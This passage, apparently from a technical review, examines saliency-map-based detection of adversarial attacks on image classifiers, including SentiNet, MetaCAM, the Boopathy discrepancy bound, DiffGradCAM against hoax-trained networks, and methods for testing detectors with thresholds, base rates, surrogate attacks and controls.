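The detection rates cover only successful attacks. For example, one patch fooled VGG-16 on 338 of 400 images, and SentiNet detected 333 of these. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker backdoor result to Faster R-CNN's coarse 12 by 12 grid, which produces less precise masks. The printed patch appeared in 541 frames of a single video, so its detection rate is weak evidence of how well detection works on other patches and scenes.

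These results are stronger than those for NoiseCAM or the exploit feature-map, mainly because SentiNet uses the maps only to pick out a region and then measures what that region does on other images, rather than relying on how a map looks. Chou and colleagues give no results without the subtraction, so it isn't clear how much combining maps adds to the test. Running SentiNet with only the mask of the predicted class would show this.

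SentiNet is also limited to attacks that cover a small area and work on many images. PGD noise covers the whole image and is made for one photograph, so no single region is likely to change the labels of other photographs. Chou and colleagues also expect difficulties with patches designed for one image. They estimate that SentiNet adds about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly for dividing the image into segments, but this assumes a faster program for the final test than the one they used. Theirs took about 2.5 seconds by itself, which would bring the total to nearly five.

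### Attempts to evade SentiNet

Chou and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks on the Grad-CAM step. By changing the whole image, they could make the map match a chosen pattern almost exactly. But a patch attacker can change only one area. When Chou and colleagues restricted the changes to one corner, the bright region stayed near that corner.

They then tried to make a patch that changes the label but hardly appears in the map. A weight $\alpha$ set the balance between these two aims. For each value of $\alpha$, they created 40 patches and tested each on 100 images. A patch counted as hidden if less than half of it overlapped the Grad-CAM region. At the best setting, the patches both fooled the network and stayed hidden in 10 per cent of cases on average. Patches that hid better were usually worse at changing the label.

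This is encouraging, but an attacker would use the best of the 40 patches, not an average one. Chou and colleagues also argue that attacking the segmentation or the choice of other classes would be very difficult, but they did not run such attacks. In their own results, partly transparent patches covering more than about 35 per cent of the image evaded SentiNet by falling on the clean side of its curve, and still succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. Chou and colleagues point out that a very large picture of a real toaster would also change the label, so it is debatable whether this counts as an attack.

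### Agreement between methods

*MetaCAM* combines up to eleven methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM. It scales each map from 0 to 1, adds the maps and keeps only the highest $k$ per cent of the sums. This should remove regions that only one method highlights by mistake.

A cell can be kept without support from every method, although the paper calls the combination a consensus. Suppose three maps give one cell the values 1, 0.9 and 0, and another cell 0.6 in each map. The sums are 1.9 and 1.8, so the first cell ranks higher despite its zero in one map. Taking the lowest value for each cell would give 0 and 0.6, so a cell would score high only if its value were high in all three maps.

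*MetaCAM* measures the quality of a map with ROAD, a test that blurs out either the most or the least important pixels and compares the network's confidence in the two cases. If confidence is 0.9 after blurring the least important pixels and 0.3 after blurring the most important, the score is (0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.3. The final score combines the results of blurring 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the pixels. For the class "cat" in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the combined map scored 0.393, while the eleven separate maps scored between −0.101 and 0.172.

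Part of this gain comes from choosing $k$. The combined map used the value of $k$ that gave the best score for this image, while the separate maps kept all their pixels. Choosing $k$ for each separate map improved their scores, though the combined map still did best. But the search also covered different combinations of methods, 64 in the main experiments, so some of the advantage may come from picking the best of many attempts on the same image.

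Adding a poor map also raised the best score, which was initially 0.295. It rose to 0.393 with Eigen-CAM, which highlighted the dog instead of the cat, and to 0.314 when a map of random numbers was added in place of Eigen-CAM. *MetaCAM* suggests that poor maps force the method to keep only the pixels with the strongest agreement. However, the random map contains no information about the image, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the methods agree on better evidence.

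None of these experiments included attacked images. Measuring agreement between the maps could help detect attacks if the maps differ more on attacked images than on clean ones, as in the toy example with Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM. But most of the methods use the same feature maps. If an attack strengthens bullfrog features, several methods may highlight the same false evidence, and the combined map would make the wrong label look better supported.

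NoiseCAM measures the disagreement between two of these methods, and its near-chance results on traffic signs suggest that disagreement alone can be a weak signal. A detector could instead measure how much the brightest 10 per cent of cells in each map overlap with those in the other maps. Two unrelated maps would share about 10 per cent of their bright cells by chance. The overlap would be useful only if it differed between clean and attacked images, and also between attacked images and images with harmless noise. Using all eleven methods would be slow, because Score-CAM alone needs 2,048 passes through the network for the last convolutional stage of ResNet-152.

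## When an activation map misleads

Researchers have shown that an attack can change a network's prediction while leaving the activation map of the predicted class almost unchanged. An operator who looks only at that map sees a normal-looking map with the wrong label.

The toy network, with its two channels and four cells, shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacked image again has an activation of 6 in both channels, but both activations are now in the top left cell. The logits are still 0.75 for "dog" and 1.8 for "cat", so the label is "cat". The map for "cat" has 7.2 at top left and 0 elsewhere. After a ReLU and normalisation, it is identical to the clean image's map for "dog". However, the map for each class has changed a great deal, with the top left value falling from 8 to 3 for "dog" and rising from 1.6 to 7.2 for "cat".

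### A lower limit on the change

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* that an attack can't avoid changing the activation map. They write that hiding an attack had looked easy because earlier work measured the map discrepancy for only one label, while they measure it for both the true label $t_0$ and the target label $t$.

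Their argument needs only the fact that a logit is the mean of its class activation map in a network with global average pooling. If the true label's logit falls, the cells of its map must fall by the same amount on average. By the triangle inequality, the absolute changes in the cells add up to at least the absolute value of their sum. For maps with $Z$ cells, this gives

$$\sum_{i,j}\big|M^{t_0}_{ij}(x)-M^{t_0}_{ij}(x')\big| \ge Z\,\big(z^{t_0}(x)-z^{t_0}(x')\big)$$

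$$\sum_{i,j}\big|M^{t}_{ij}(x')-M^{t}_{ij}(x)\big| \ge Z\,\big(z^{t}(x')-z^{t}(x)\big)$$

Let $m(x) = z^{t_0}(x) - z^{t}(x)$ be the margin, the lead of the true label over the target label. Adding the two lines shows that the total change $S$ in both maps satisfies

$$S \ge Z\,\big(m(x)-m(x')\big)$$

In the original attack on the toy network, the margin falls from 0.1 to −1.05. With four cells, the total change must be at least 4 × 1.15 = 4.6. The actual total is 5.4, with 3 in the dog map and 2.4 in the cat map. The extra 0.8 comes from the top left cell of the cat map, which falls by 0.4 while the cat logit rises. That fall adds 0.4 to the total, and the bottom right cell has to rise by another 0.4 to offset it.

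Boopathy and colleagues divide each map by the number of cells and average over the two labels, so their discrepancy is $D = S/2Z$. Their published bound also leaves out the attacked image's margin, which is zero or negative whenever the attack succeeds:

$$D \ge \tfrac12\, m(x)$$

This version holds for every successful attack on an image, but it can be much weaker. For the toy image, $D$ is 0.675, the bound with both margins is 0.575, and the published bound is 0.05.

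On test images the published bound was closer to the discrepancy. Boopathy and colleagues report a median discrepancy of 9.82 and a median bound of 8.11 for a small MNIST network, and 4.36 and 3.54 for CIFAR-10. Each median summarizes a separate distribution, so the figures don't show how close the bound was on any single image. Boopathy and colleagues don't name the attack. If it stopped just past the class boundary, the missing margin would be close to zero, which would make the published bound tight.

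Another experiment tested attacks designed to keep the maps unchanged, which a larger perturbation should make easier. On CIFAR-10, each 1 per cent increase in the allowed perturbation changed the discrepancy by about 0.15 per cent when the attack had to preserve only the true label's map, and by about 0.05 per cent when it had to preserve both labels' maps. In one example, where the network labels a monkey "fish", an attack that preserved the map for "monkey" disturbed the map for "fish" more than ordinary PGD did.

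The difference between one label and two is a matter of degree. With each change divided by the range of the clean map, the smallest average discrepancy on CIFAR-10 was 1.95 for one label and 2.50 for two. The true label's map changed noticeably even when it was the only map the attack had to preserve.

### Limits of the bound

The discrepancy $D$ is the average change per cell over both maps. If an attack moves the toy image's margin from 0.1 to just below zero, $D$ can be as small as 0.05, on maps with values of up to 8. Attacks such as DeepFool, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, may therefore cause little visible change in the maps for images that the network was unsure about.

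The bound also requires complete, signed maps on their original scale. Applying a ReLU to the toy maps reduces their total change to 4.4, below the bound's minimum of 4.6. If the software also divides each map by its own maximum, the dog map doesn't change and the cat map changes by only 0.2. The proof also doesn't apply to Grad-CAM maps in VGG, because their mean need not equal the logit.

Even when an activation map's values are guaranteed to change, its pattern may not. Boopathy and colleagues print Kendall's tau, which measures whether two maps rank their cells in the same order, beneath their example maps. In the original toy attack, the cells in both maps keep their order, so Kendall's tau stays at 1 for both labels.

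The bound is useful to an analyst who has the clean image, but not to a detector, which has to work without it.

### Training for stable maps

The bound can help train a network, although it doesn't provide a detector. If $D$ stays below half the clean margin for every allowed perturbation, none of them can change the label to the target. Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a penalty for map discrepancy to the training loss. Training doesn't specify a target label, so they weighted the change in each wrong label's map by the probability the network assigned to that label on the perturbed image.

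The method has two versions. Int searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most. Int2 searches for the one that raises the classification loss most, then penalises the change in the maps. Both compute the classification loss on clean images only. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 200-step PGD attack that can change each pixel value by up to 8 or 10 levels on the 8-bit scale.

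| Training | No attack | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial | 72.0 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Int, true label's map only | 68.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Int | 73.5 | 27.0 | 21.0 |
| Int2 | 69.0 | 29.0 | 22.0 |

Penalising changes in the maps for both kinds of label worked much better here than penalising changes in the true label's map alone. But on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, penalising only the true label's map did better, reaching 26.5 per cent at 8/255 compared with 21.5 per cent for Int, which penalises both. Ordinary adversarial training reached 28.5 per cent on that network. The advantage of using several labels therefore depends on the network, even though the bound applies to both networks.

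On MNIST, adversarial training was more accurate than Int and Int2 at the perturbation size used in training (89.0 per cent against 79.0 and 84.5). With perturbations a third larger, its accuracy fell to zero, while Int's was 14.0 per cent and Int2's was 38.5 per cent. Each figure comes from 200 images, so an accuracy of 27 per cent, for example, is uncertain by about 6 points either way. The perturbations grew gradually and reached full size only at the end of training, which may have weakened all the robust networks. These results date from 2020 and are useful mainly as a test of the idea.

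### Same probabilities, different maps

Boopathy and colleagues take each class's map as given, although part of it is undetermined because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that adding the same term to every logit can greatly change a map that uses logit gradients.

Suppose someone adds 3 to both classes' weights on channel 2 of the toy network, making them 2.5 for "dog" and 4 for "cat". The clean logits rise to 4.5 and 4.4, so their difference is still 0.1. Both logits also rise by the same amount on any other image, so the altered network gives exactly the same probabilities as the original. But the dog map now has 8 at top left and 10 at bottom right, so its peak has moved from the dog to the other object.

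The alteration also changes the balance between promotion and suppression. In the original network, the attack lowers the dog logit and raises the cat logit. In the altered one, it raises both, from 4.5 to 5.25 for "dog" and from 4.4 to 6.3 for "cat". The attack now looks like promotion alone, although the two networks' probabilities match both before and after it. The balance that Xu and colleagues measured therefore can't be determined from the probabilities alone.

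Ordinary training probably keeps this ambiguity small. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradients with respect to the logits sum to zero across the classes, so training doesn't push all classes' weights on a channel in the same direction. An analyst can't rely on this if someone has tampered with the network.

### Mapping the difference between classes

A contrastive map removes the ambiguity by showing the evidence for one class over another. For "dog" minus "cat", the map is 6.4 at the top left and −6 at the bottom right in both versions of the toy network. Its mean is the margin of 0.1. After the attack, the values are 4.8 and −9, and the mean is −1.05. The total change is 1.6 + 3 = 4.6, the minimum that the triangle inequality allows. The separate dog and cat maps change by a combined total of 5.4 in the original network and 15.4 in the altered one.

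Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) build such a map for networks with many classes in *DiffGradCAM*. They follow the Grad-CAM procedure but replace the logit with a difference:

$$\Delta^c = z^c - \beta$$

The baseline $\beta$ summarises the logits of the other classes. It can be their mean, their maximum, or a smooth compromise called log-sum-exp:

$$\beta_{\text{LSE}} = \log\Big(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne c} e^{z^j}\Big)$$

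where $C$ is the number of classes. For logits of 9 for a spaniel, 7 for another dog and 2 for a bullfrog, the three baselines are 4.5, 7 and about 6.3. The mean subtracts half of the other dog's map and half of the bullfrog's. Log-sum-exp takes more than 99 per cent of its baseline map from the other dog, because that is by far the stronger rival.

A Grad-CAM map that starts from the probability is already contrastive. Cai (2025) proves in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that, before the ReLU, it equals

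$$E^{\text{post}}_c = p_c \sum_{k\neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

where $E_k$ is the signed Grad-CAM map for the logit of class $k$. Dividing by $p_c(1-p_c)$ gives the log-sum-exp version of DiffGradCAM. The two should therefore look the same after normalisation unless the probability is so close to 1 that its gradient vanishes. In an example from Cai, ResNet-18 gave "axolotl" a probability above $1-10^{-15}$, and the probability-based map failed to show the animal.

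Cai solves this by adding the ordinary logit map back in. The resulting map stays visible at high confidence, but it is ambiguous again. For "dog" in the toy network, the bottom right cell would be −1.21 in the original version and 1.79 in the altered one.

Contrastive maps can hide how an attack changed the evidence for each class. The two leading classes often get almost mirror-image maps, as *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) also found. The fall from −6 to −9 in the toy map could mean less evidence for "dog", more for "cat", or both. To tell which, an analyst still needs the individual map for each class and some confidence that the network has not been altered.

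Other methods define the contrast differently. *CASE* (2025) averages the gradients of the classes that the network most often confuses with the target class, then removes the part of the target gradient that points along that average. In the altered toy network, this would move the dog map's peak back to the top left, but the map's values would still differ from the original network's. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses integrated gradients to divide the margin between two classes among learned concepts instead of cells. The sign of each share shows which class the concept favours.

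### Networks trained to show misleading maps

Piland and colleagues tested DiffGradCAM on networks trained to classify normally while producing misleading maps. Their benchmark, Salience-Hoax Activation Maps (SHAM), rewards a network for placing its map near the edges of the image, whatever the image contains. In a 7 by 7 map, the hoax pattern fills 28 of the 49 cells. They chose this area to match the typical spread of maps from networks trained with human guidance, so that the spread alone wouldn't reveal the hoax.

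Piland and colleagues first used networks that sort iris photographs into seven classes, such as real eyes, printouts and textured contact lenses. Five networks trained with the hoax pattern averaged a score of 0.977, compared with 0.972 for five trained on regions marked by people, so the networks with misleading maps classified no worse. Piland and colleagues call this score both accuracy and AUROC. In their examples, Grad-CAM followed the hoax pattern, while DiffGradCAM highlighted relevant parts of the eye.

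For ImageNet, four existing networks were trained for one more epoch with the hoax pattern, and their maps of 5,000 images were compared before and after this training. The table shows the mean squared difference between maps scaled from 0 to 1, where lower values mean the maps changed less. DiffGradCAM++ applies the same contrast to Grad-CAM++.

| Map | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
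|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| DiffGradCAM, maximum | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| DiffGradCAM, log-sum-exp | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.173 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++, mean | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

With the mean baseline, DiffGradCAM changed 55 to 84 per cent less than Grad-CAM on three of the networks, but slightly more on ConvNeXt. This is an improvement, but it falls short of the abstract's claim that the method is "not susceptible to passive fooling". Plain Grad-CAM++ did almost as well as its contrastive version on every network.

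The theory doesn't fully explain the results. All three baselines (the mean, maximum and log-sum-exp) cancel a term common to all logits, yet only the mean did consistently well on the first three networks. Piland and colleagues explain that the strongest of many rival logits varies a lot, which makes the maximum and log-sum-exp maps less stable. An extra epoch of training can also change a map without any hoax, so training the same networks for one ordinary epoch would show how much of each difference to expect.

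Small differences in the table may also come from the software. HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, gives the same map as Grad-CAM at the layer before global average pooling. Yet on ResNet-50 the reported difference is 0.217 for HiResCAM and 0.232 for Grad-CAM. If both maps come from that layer, the software must handle them differently.

On networks without the hoax, DiffGradCAM with the mean baseline was nearly identical to Grad-CAM, with a mean squared difference below 0.001, which is why Piland and colleagues recommend it as a replacement. The similarity also shows that this baseline reveals little about an attack on an ImageNet network. Each rival class contributes only 1/999 of the mean, so raising the target label's logit by 10 lowers $\Delta$ for the true label by only about 0.01, even if that increase changes the prediction. When the target label is known,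 subtracting its map directly is more informative.

### Why adversarial training makes saliency maps sparser

Training can change a network's maps even when nobody intends it. Adversarial training usually makes gradient saliency maps sparser, highlighting fewer pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*.

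For a small $L_\infty$ budget $\epsilon$, a perturbation can change a score $f$ by at most about

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big) \approx \epsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$$

where the norm on the right is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Training against such perturbations therefore acts like a penalty on that sum. Take two gradients of equal Euclidean length, (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). Their sums are 1.4 and 1, so the penalty favours the gradient that depends on a single pixel. Under an $L_2$ budget, both gradients would cost the same.

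Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes. As the numbers of images and hidden units grow and the budget shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects, among the classifiers with the lowest expected loss, one that minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the images, $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures the complexity of the network, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training rather than the original method of Mądry and colleagues, and it doesn't extend to deep networks.

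In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adversarial training reduced the sum of the absolute gradients and raised the share of values below a fixed threshold. That share would also rise if the gradient shrank uniformly, so Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall size, is a better test. Hoyer sparsity increased with the $L_\infty$ budget but not under $L_2$ training, as the theory predicts. A sparse map may therefore reflect the norm used in training, so it isn't enough to show that the network relies on better evidence.

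### Smoothing feature maps during training

Sparser maps are not always more stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a smoothing block. The block resembles the denoising blocks of Xie and colleagues, with a Gaussian blur as the filter, but it is meant to make saliency maps more stable.

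The table gives their results for maps of the plain gradient. The Gini index is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the gradient. Output instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the logits.

| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Gini index | Output instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
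| Fashion MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion MNIST | With smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | With smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
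| ImageNette | With smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but less stable by this measure. Smoothing recovered some of the stability on Fashion MNIST and ImageNette but almost none on CIFAR-10, and the maps remained less stable than those from ordinary training on every dataset. The choice of filter also mattered. Median filtering lowered the instability of plain gradients on Fashion MNIST to 10.01 but raised the instability of integrated gradients from 9.19 to 11.94.

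Bhusal and colleagues link stability to curvature, how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. Their proof uses a single-layer model, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, whose gradient is always a multiple of $w$. A perturbation can change the size or sign of this gradient, but not which pixels have the largest gradient in absolute value. In a deep network, a perturbation can also change which pixels these are, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

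They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate the maps from 1 to 5. Average trust in the classification was 2.02 with ordinary training, 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. In a side-by-side comparison, 58 per cent of participants found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand. These ratings covered Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, where both kinds of adversarially trained network were about ten points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones. A clearer map can therefore lead people to trust a classifier more even when it makes more mistakes on clean images.

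### Detectors tuned on ordinary networks

The results of Bhusal and colleagues and of Lunk and colleagues suggest that a detection threshold set on an ordinary network may not suit an adversarially trained one, though neither group tested a detector. Suppose the entropy detector of Amirian and colleagues gives a clean image a score of 0.38 and an attacked one 0.66, with a threshold of 0.5. If the response maps of a sparser network cover only half the area, the scores fall to about 0.19 and 0.33. Both are now below 0.5, so the detector misses the attack, although a lower threshold would still separate the two images.

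Yang and colleagues measure the spread of attribution scores as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which could fall in the same way. If more than three quarters of the input values contribute almost nothing, this distance is close to zero, however strong the remaining contributions are.

The evidence for class activation maps is less direct, because both 2026 studies used gradients with respect to pixels. Boopathy and colleagues measured how much a perturbation could disturb the true label's map without changing the prediction. On a subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255, the rank correlation between the original and disturbed maps was 0.67 for an ordinary network, 0.88 after adversarial training and 0.95 after Int. A detector that relies on unstable maps would probably have a weaker signal on the robust networks.

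Anyone who moves a detector to a network with smoothing blocks would need to reset the detector's threshold and test it against new attacks. A detector with learned weights may also need retraining. For example, Harder and colleagues' detector uses the frequencies of feature maps, which a smoothing block changes for both clean and attacked images.

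## Testing whether a detector works

The entropy detector of Amirian and colleagues caught 91.7 per cent of one-pixel attacks at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. An operator's results could differ, depending on how the researchers set the threshold, which images they counted as attacked, and whether something other than an attack can raise the score.

### The threshold and the false positive rate

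A researcher should set the threshold on one group of clean images and measure the detector on another. Choosing the threshold, layer or type of map that gives the best results on the test images makes the detector look better than it is. *Learning to Verify* (2026) divides its training images into four separate parts and keeps the official test set for the final evaluation. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold on a clean development set, with a target of 2 per cent false positives, without using the test images.

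A detector's false positive rate on new images can differ from its target, so a study also has to report the measured rate. When Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight detectors in 2021, they set one called SFAD to a false positive rate of 10 per cent, but it flagged 16.4 per cent of clean images from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They set another, MagNet, to 5 per cent, and it flagged 0.9 per cent. MagNet also caught very few attacks on these images, perhaps partly because its threshold was so strict.

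Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many clean images. If a detector flags ten out of 1,000, the measured rate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. Even if it flags none, the true rate could be about 0.3 per cent.

### Why most alarms can be false

Small differences in the false positive rate matter because attacks are probably rare. Suppose a service receives a million images, 1,000 of them attacked, and its detector catches 91.7 per cent of attacks with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The detector flags 917 attacked images and 9,990 of the 999,000 clean ones, so only about 8 per cent of the images it flags are attacked.

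In general, if a share $\pi$ of all images is attacked, the true positive rate is $t$ and the false positive rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

If half the images were attacked, as in many test sets, about 99 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real. Most papers call this share precision. Precision measured on such a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in a service with few attacks.

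Even if the detector caught every attack on this service, the share of real alarms would rise only to about 9 per cent. To make half the alarms real, the operator would have to lower the false positive rate to about 0.09 per cent without losing any detections. At the present false positive rate, a person who spends ten seconds on each flagged image would need about 30 hours to check them all.

### Counting successful attacks separately

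Suppose a researcher perturbs 1,000 images and 600 of them fool the classifier. The detector flags 300 of those 600 and 380 of the 400 that failed to fool it. Its detection rate is 68 per cent over all perturbed images but only 50 per cent over the successful attacks. A study should report both rates, along with the share of all attacks that fool the classifier and escape the detector, which is 30 per cent here. It should also start from images that the classifier labels correctly, because if a label was already wrong, a wrong label after the attack is not evidence that the attack worked.

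### New attacks and new networks

A detector that learns the traces of one attack can miss another. NSS, one of the eight detectors in the 2021 comparison, uses pixel statistics and was trained on PGD examples. On handwritten digits, it caught every FGSM example but only 0.01 per cent of the examples from JSMA, which changes few pixels. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests for this problem by training a detector on PGD and applying it, without retraining, to four other attacks.

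A detector's results also depend on which network the attacker uses to prepare the image. Aldahdooh and colleagues built a surrogate for their CIFAR-10 classifier that differed only by one added dropout layer, which switches off random units during training. They prepared attacks on the surrogate and then used them against the original classifier. The table shows the percentage of PGD examples that each of three detectors caught when pixel values could change by up to 16 on the 8-bit scale.

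| Detector | Uses | Attack made on the protected network | Attack made on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | Activations and uncertainty | 99.9 | 0.3 |
| LID | Distances between activations | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| NSS | Pixel statistics | 93.2 | 91.2 |

The first two detectors apparently learned to recognise the extreme activations that PGD produces in the network it was designed to fool. An attack from the surrogate can change the label without producing those activations. Map-based detectors also rely on the network's response, so they need to be tested against surrogate attacks too.

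*GraphRectify* (2026) addresses the separate problem of moving the detector itself to another classifier. It tests every method on the same images and with the same random starting points for the attacks, so differences in the results come from the methods.

Figures from separate papers are much harder to compare. Amirian and colleagues list a detection rate of 85.9 per cent for feature squeezing on ImageNet, while Aldahdooh and colleagues quote, from another study, 43 per cent for FGSM and 64 per cent for its iterative form. Amirian and colleagues warn that they cannot guarantee that the attack settings were identical.

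### Controls

A detector can flag clean images that are unusual for harmless reasons. Four controls help show whether it responds to attacks or to something else.

To test whether any small change to the pixels raises the detector's score, the researcher adds Gaussian noise to the clean version of each attacked image, at the same strength as the adversarial perturbation. Tan and colleagues did this for NoiseCAM. Adding a mirrored copy of the perturbation to the clean image is a useful second control. The mirrored copy keeps the clusters that Gaussian noise lacks, but it usually does not change the label because it no longer lines up with the image.

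Blur and compression are common in ordinary photographs, so the researcher should apply them to clean images and count the false alarms. Applying them to attacked images shows whether the detector still works after a website has resized or compressed them. Both groups must go through the same steps. If the clean images are compressed files and the attacked ones are not, a detector can tell them apart by the compression traces.

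When a photograph contains several objects, its map can spread over a wide area. In the earlier entropy detector example, a second object that doubled the number of varied patches would raise the clean image's score from 0.38 to 0.76, above the threshold of 0.5, and the detector would wrongly flag it. An overall false positive rate can hide this problem. If a tenth of the clean images contain several objects and the detector flags 6 per cent of them, but only 0.44 per cent of the rest, the overall rate is still 1 per cent.

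Testing the detector on clean images that the network misclassifies shows whether it finds attacks or only uncertain predictions. If it flagged 1 per cent of correctly classified clean images, 60 per cent of misclassified clean images and 65 per cent of attacked images, it would be mainly an error detector. That may be useful, but an alarm would not be evidence that someone had tampered with the image. Comparing clean and attacked images that the network classifies with the same confidence makes the test stricter.

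Many studies remove misclassified images before testing, which can make the false positive rate look too low. Carrara and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector flagged fewer than 2 per cent of correctly classified photographs but about 10 per cent of misclassified ones. If the classifier misclassified a quarter of all photographs, the overall false positive rate would be about 4 per cent.

The same arithmetic partly answers the question for the entropy detector. Amirian and colleagues do not specify whether their clean images included those that VGG19 misclassified. If so, and if these made up about 30 per cent of the clean images, a total false positive rate of 1 per cent means that the detector flagged at most 3.3 per cent of the misclassified images. It caught more than 90 per cent of attacked images at the same threshold, so in that case it could not have been responding to errors alone.

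### Eight detectors on four datasets

Aldahdooh and colleagues compared detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet, counting only successful attacks. The table shows the average percentage of white-box attacks that each detector caught, with its average false positive rate in brackets.

| Detector | What it checks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
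|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | Rarity of activations, uncertainty | 53.0 (2.3) | 46.3 (3.9) | 48.7 (8.6) | 30.6 (1.9) |
| LID | Distances between activations | 76.1 (1.2) | 67.1 (10.0) | 58.5 (10.8) | 45.9 (8.1) |
| NSS | Pixel statistics | 77.2 (0) | 47.9 (6.6) | 54.2 (0.5) | 44.8 (21.9) |
| Feature squeezing | Change in output after simplifying the image | 94.6 (5.3) | 43.9 (5.1) | 35.1 (5.1) | 28.6 (5.3) |
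| MagNet | Error when another network reconstructs the image | 78.7 (0.2) | 10.1 (0.8) | 40.4 (0.5) | 1.2 (0.9) |
| DNR | Confidence of extra classifiers | 67.2 (10.0) | 27.2 (10.0) | 34.5 (10.0) | – |
| SFAD | Confidence and agreement of extra classifiers | 90.0 (10.8) | 51.7 (10.9) | 49.8 (11.0) | 35.5 (16.4) |
| NIC | Usual patterns within and between layers | 99.8 (10.1) | 78.7 (10.1) | 85.7 (10.0) | 100 (10.1) |

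The false positive rates differ too much to rank the detectors fairly. Feature squeezing gives the clearest comparison between datasets, because its false positive rate stayed close to 5 per cent while its detection rate fell from 94.6 to 28.6 per cent. Most detectors did much worse on the harder images, even though LID and KD+BU were trained on the same attack they were tested on.

Part of the fall comes from the attacks. FGSM changed each pixel by 32 to 80 levels on the 8-bit scale on MNIST, but by 8 to 32 on CIFAR-10. At a strength of 32, which was tested on both datasets, feature squeezing still fell from 97.8 per cent on MNIST to 32.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, but MagNet detected every adversarial image on both and LID improved from 81.7 to 94.2 per cent. At a strength of 16, however, MagNet detected only 3.1 per cent of those on CIFAR-10. A detector can therefore look perfect or useless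 depending on the size of the perturbation, so a study should test several sizes.

Stronger attacks can be easier or harder to catch, depending on the detector. When the strength of iterative FGSM on CIFAR-10 increased from 8 to 16 levels, KD+BU's detection rate rose from 84.5 to 99.6 per cent, while feature squeezing's fell from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent.

Aldahdooh and colleagues write that they trained NSS on all the successfully attacked test images, so its scores may be too high. NIC detected 100 per cent of attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, across 17 white-box and four black-box attack types, but missed a fifth of the white-box attacks on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, it may have detected a difference in how the program prepared the clean and attacked images. Sending unperturbed images through the attack program would test this.

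For full-size ImageNet photographs, Aldahdooh and colleagues rely on results from other papers, including false positive rates of about 14.5 per cent for both LID and NIC. They conclude that no robust detector existed at the time.

### Out-of-distribution detectors under attack

Out-of-distribution detectors flag images that differ from a classifier's training data, such as a photograph of a plant given to a network that knows only vehicles. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether 16 of these detectors also flag attacked images. All 16 are post-hoc, meaning that an operator can add them to a trained classifier without retraining it.

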